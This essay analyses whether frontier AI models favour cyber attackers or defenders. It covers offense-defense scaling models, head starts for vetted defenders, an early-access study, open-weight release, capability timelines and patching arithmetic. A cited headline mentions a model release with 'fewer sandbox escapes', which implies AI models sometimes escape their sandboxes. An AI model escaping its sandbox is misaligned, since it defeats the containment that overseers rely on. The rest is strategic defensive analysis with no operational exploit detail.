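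The best-known analysis is *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019). Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D) / N. If both sides find 10 of 100 flaws, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. That number rises to 25 if both find 50, then falls to 9 if both find 90 and to zero if both find all 100. Improving both sides equally therefore helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

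This result depends on the strong assumptions that each side finds flaws at random, independently of the other and in direct proportion to its effort, and that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed some of these assumptions and found that the basic pattern still held. They also found that overlapping discoveries help the defender, and suspected that automated tools would produce more overlap than people do. The curl project has had different people report the same flaw after using the same tools, which suggests their suspicion was right.

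The formula also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, which by 2026 was its least realistic assumption. The last column below assumes instead that they fix only 40% of those flaws before an attacker can use them.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 90 | 9 | 58 |
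| 100 | 0 | 60 |

If repairs are so slow that defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find, better models for everyone help attackers. When defenders fix a share f of their findings, the number of unfixed flaws an attacker finds peaks when each side finds N/(2f) flaws, where N is the total number of flaws. If f is below one half, that peak is above N, so attackers keep gaining until both sides have found every flaw. In Anthropic's open-source scans, maintainers had patched about one in eight reported flaws by November, though many of the reports were recent and most of the flaws were probably not worth an attacker's time.

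Murphy and Stone object to the scaling argument on different grounds. The argument relies on defenders investing more as the threat grows, and many organisations don't. In the British survey they cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone think this neglect was often a sensible gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and a small firm was rarely worth their time. AI makes many of these firms worth attacking by making each attack cheaper.

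*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a more recent model, which drops the assumption that the number of flaws is fixed. Defenders have limited capacity to patch, and the number of attackers targeting each flaw can grow for as long as it stays open. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the number of attackers using a flaw doubles every month. If the chance that the flaw is still open halves every two weeks, the expected number of attackers with a working target halves each month. If that chance halves only every two months, the expected number grows by about 40% a month. Real attackers would eventually run out of targets or lose interest, and the paper also covers a version in which they do. But the example shows how a fairly modest slowdown in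 patching can cause the expected number to grow, and why better discovery can't make up for it.

These models don't show whether AI currently helps attackers or defenders more in practice. In September 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but warned that more autonomous systems could change this. That judgment predates Mythos-class models, so it is weak evidence about what a general release of one would do.

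### Giving defenders a head start

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI company's choice of how long to withhold a new model from attackers after giving it to defenders. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. They assume each step has a fixed chance of succeeding in any week, and that a better AI model raises that chance.

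Defenders lose time because they have more steps to complete than attackers. With the success rates Landolt and colleagues use for Mythos Preview, an attacker would need about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit, and a defender would need about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If attackers have only the older Claude Opus 4.6, they would need nearly 12 weeks, and the defender would usually ship the patch first.

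In the full model, upgrading both attackers and defenders from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and left defenders about as badly off as before. When only defenders had Mythos Preview, the frequency was 0.26. The best head start for defenders was 24 weeks.

I would not plan around the 168 days, and neither should a regulator.

The success rates come from a panel of five simulated experts running on GPT-5.1, and Landolt and colleagues had to choose a value for the cost of delay because nobody can observe it. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start drops to 84 days. The finding that some head start is better than none is more robust, as it held in 80% to 95% of runs with varied success rates. But attackers in this model get the new AI only when its developer releases it, and the model doesn't include rival developers or open-weight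 models.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts them back in. Attackers can steal a model, copy it, buy access through a middleman or wait for somebody else to release an equal one. A head start works only if defenders turn their access into installed protection before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If both happen at constant average rates, the chance of this is

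μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is how many times a year a typical defender could finish deploying protection, λ is the same rate for attackers finding a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years.

A six-month head start succeeds about 52% of the time if defenders need six months on average and attackers need a year. If defenders need a year and attackers six months, it succeeds 26% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would succeed only a third of the time. In the second case, a developer would gain more from helping defenders deploy faster than from withholding the model for longer. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

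### What early access did for the Glasswing companies

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best real-world evidence. It compares 13 large American organisations in Glasswing with Chinese technology companies that Anthropic's rules excluded. After the launch, the Glasswing group more than doubled its published vulnerabilities relative to the Chinese companies, and published about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. The group took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

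The share of the group's flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk reads the fall as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. That may be so, but if a company publishes twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves without anyone being safer. The result is good evidence that the extra publications did not cause a wave of attacks within the period studied, but much weaker evidence that they prevented any attacks.

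After Glasswing launched, independent researchers who had worked only on the participating companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Some of the benefit of selective access therefore spread to companies that Anthropic had not selected.

Mosk acknowledges that the study has limits. Anthropic chose the companies, Chinese firms publish flaws under different rules, and the data do not show whether customers installed the fixes. Large American software makers are also the defenders most likely to use a head start well, so the results are weak evidence of what a hospital or a water company would have done with one.

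### Open-weight models for defenders whom vetting excludes

Vetting shuts out some honest defenders, such as a researcher with no employer, a company in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, or a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient data to an outside server. They can all download an open-weight model without asking anyone. After attackers broke into its systems, Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it also didn't have to send the attackers' files and the stolen passwords to an outside provider. It later advised leaving the safeguards on hosted models in place and keeping a tested self-hosted model ready for work that they refuse.

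Commey argues for open weights on the grounds that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get an equally good one elsewhere. If a state-backed group already has an equal model, restricting this one does not hinder the group and leaves defenders with less. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that it is too late to keep strong offensive capabilities from malicious users, since freely available models are already very useful for many attack tasks.

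Both arguments are weaker for less capable criminals, who have no substitute for a released model and would gain almost its full benefit. Some might not bother to remove a downloaded model's safeguards, but the developer cannot recall the model once they have a copy. A small hospital could download Kimi K3 but not run it itself, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors. It would have to rent the model from a hosting company and send its data outside after all.

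Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions, the share for controlled access varied between 8% and 32%.

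Excluded defenders have good reason to use existing open-weight models, because attackers have them too and abstaining protects nobody. The case for releasing the weights of a Mythos-class model is much weaker, because doing so would give excluded defenders parity with attackers but immediately end the lead of defenders who already have access.

### How long the lead has lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The table shows how some later models compared.

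| Model | Available from | Evidence | Who can use it without the usual filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 120 exploits on ExploitGym, against 157 for Mythos Preview | Vetted users, in part |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Anyone with the hardware |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | Ranked above Claude Mythos 5 on The Last Ones | Vetted users, in part |
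| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 (weights) | Finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts; Mythos Preview had first managed three | Anyone with the hardware |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Autumn 2026 | Solved Zero Energy in every completed run | Vetted businesses |

OpenAI caught up sooner than the forecast predicted, with a model close to Mythos Preview within weeks and a clearly comparable one by the summer. But the forecast was about "many other AI companies", and OpenAI is only one. Its filters and vetting also limited most attackers' use of its models. For defenders, the more important date is when anyone can use an equally good model.

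AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. If AISI's four-to-seven-month estimate is counted from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April, open-weight models would match it on cyber tasks between early August and early November.

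Kimi K3 was released just before that period and did not quite match Mythos Preview. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in its first tests and 16 for Opus 4.6, though the test conditions may have differed slightly. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, and Mosk cites a government score of 57% for Mythos Preview. AISI's estimate compares open-weight models with Opus, and the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was unusually large, so open-weight models may take longer than the usual lag to catch up with Mythos Preview.

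A reasonable guess is that defenders' lead over freely available models lasts six to nine months from April 2026, ending between October 2026 and January 2027. This fits the early end of Anthropic's forecast. The lead that Glasswing created may therefore already be over, and a theft could have ended it sooner without the public knowing.

The best closed models have also kept improving. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported another improvement in finding flaws in November. Vetted defenders can therefore keep a lead of several months for as long as the closed models stay ahead. Each new model gives them a limited time to fix the flaws that the previous one could not find, before attackers can find them too. But it doesn't give them more time to fix the older flaws, which an attacker with last spring's level of ability can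 already find.

### What defenders can fix in that time

The value of a lead depends on how quickly defenders use it. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every T days, the share still unfixed when a lead of L days ends is 0.5^(L/T).

| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Open after 3 months | Open after 6 months | Open after 9 months | Open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
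| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 59% | 50% |

A six-month lead leaves 25% of the flaws open if defenders can halve the number of open flaws every three months, and about 71% if halving takes twelve. Doubling the speed of repair has the same effect as doubling the lead. Developers have little control over how soon a rival catches up, so repair speed is the better thing to work on.

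Even in the faster case, where a quarter of the flaws are still open, an attacker who independently finds ten of the original flaws has a 94% chance that at least one is open. Reducing the open share to 10% would take ten months at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one. Mozilla fixed the flaws it knew about faster than the rate in any row of the table, closing all 271 of its Firefox findings. Many volunteer projects are probably slower than the rate in the last row.

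The calculation leaves out the time users take to install a patch. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of 63 days to fix a known flaw in the software sector. If installation takes up the last two months of a six-month lead, defenders have only four months to find flaws and write patches. Even at the faster rate, about 40% of the flaws would remain unfixed.

It also leaves out new flaws. If programmers add 5 for every 100 original flaws each month, the open share after six months is about 41% at the faster rate and 96% at the slower one. At the faster rate it would never fall below about 22%, however long the lead lasted. AI-written code could raise the number of new flaws, but Brockman says OpenAI is starting to train models specifically to write more secure code, and hopes that mathematical proofs can rule out some kinds of flaw.

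Some flaws also matter more than others. A team that fixes the most dangerous quarter first may remove most of the risk within weeks, while one that starts with the easiest could fix three-quarters of its list and be hardly any safer. The percentages are therefore too pessimistic for a team that can tell which flaws an attacker would want, and too optimistic for one that can't.

Systems that nobody updates are the hardest omission to correct for. If one computer in ten never receives a patch, the average share of flaws still open after six months at the faster rate is about 33% instead of 25%. That average combines nine computers that have a quarter of their flaws left with one that still has all of them, and the published patches show attackers where to look for those flaws. A longer lead would not help that computer unless its owner used the time to disconnect or replace it.
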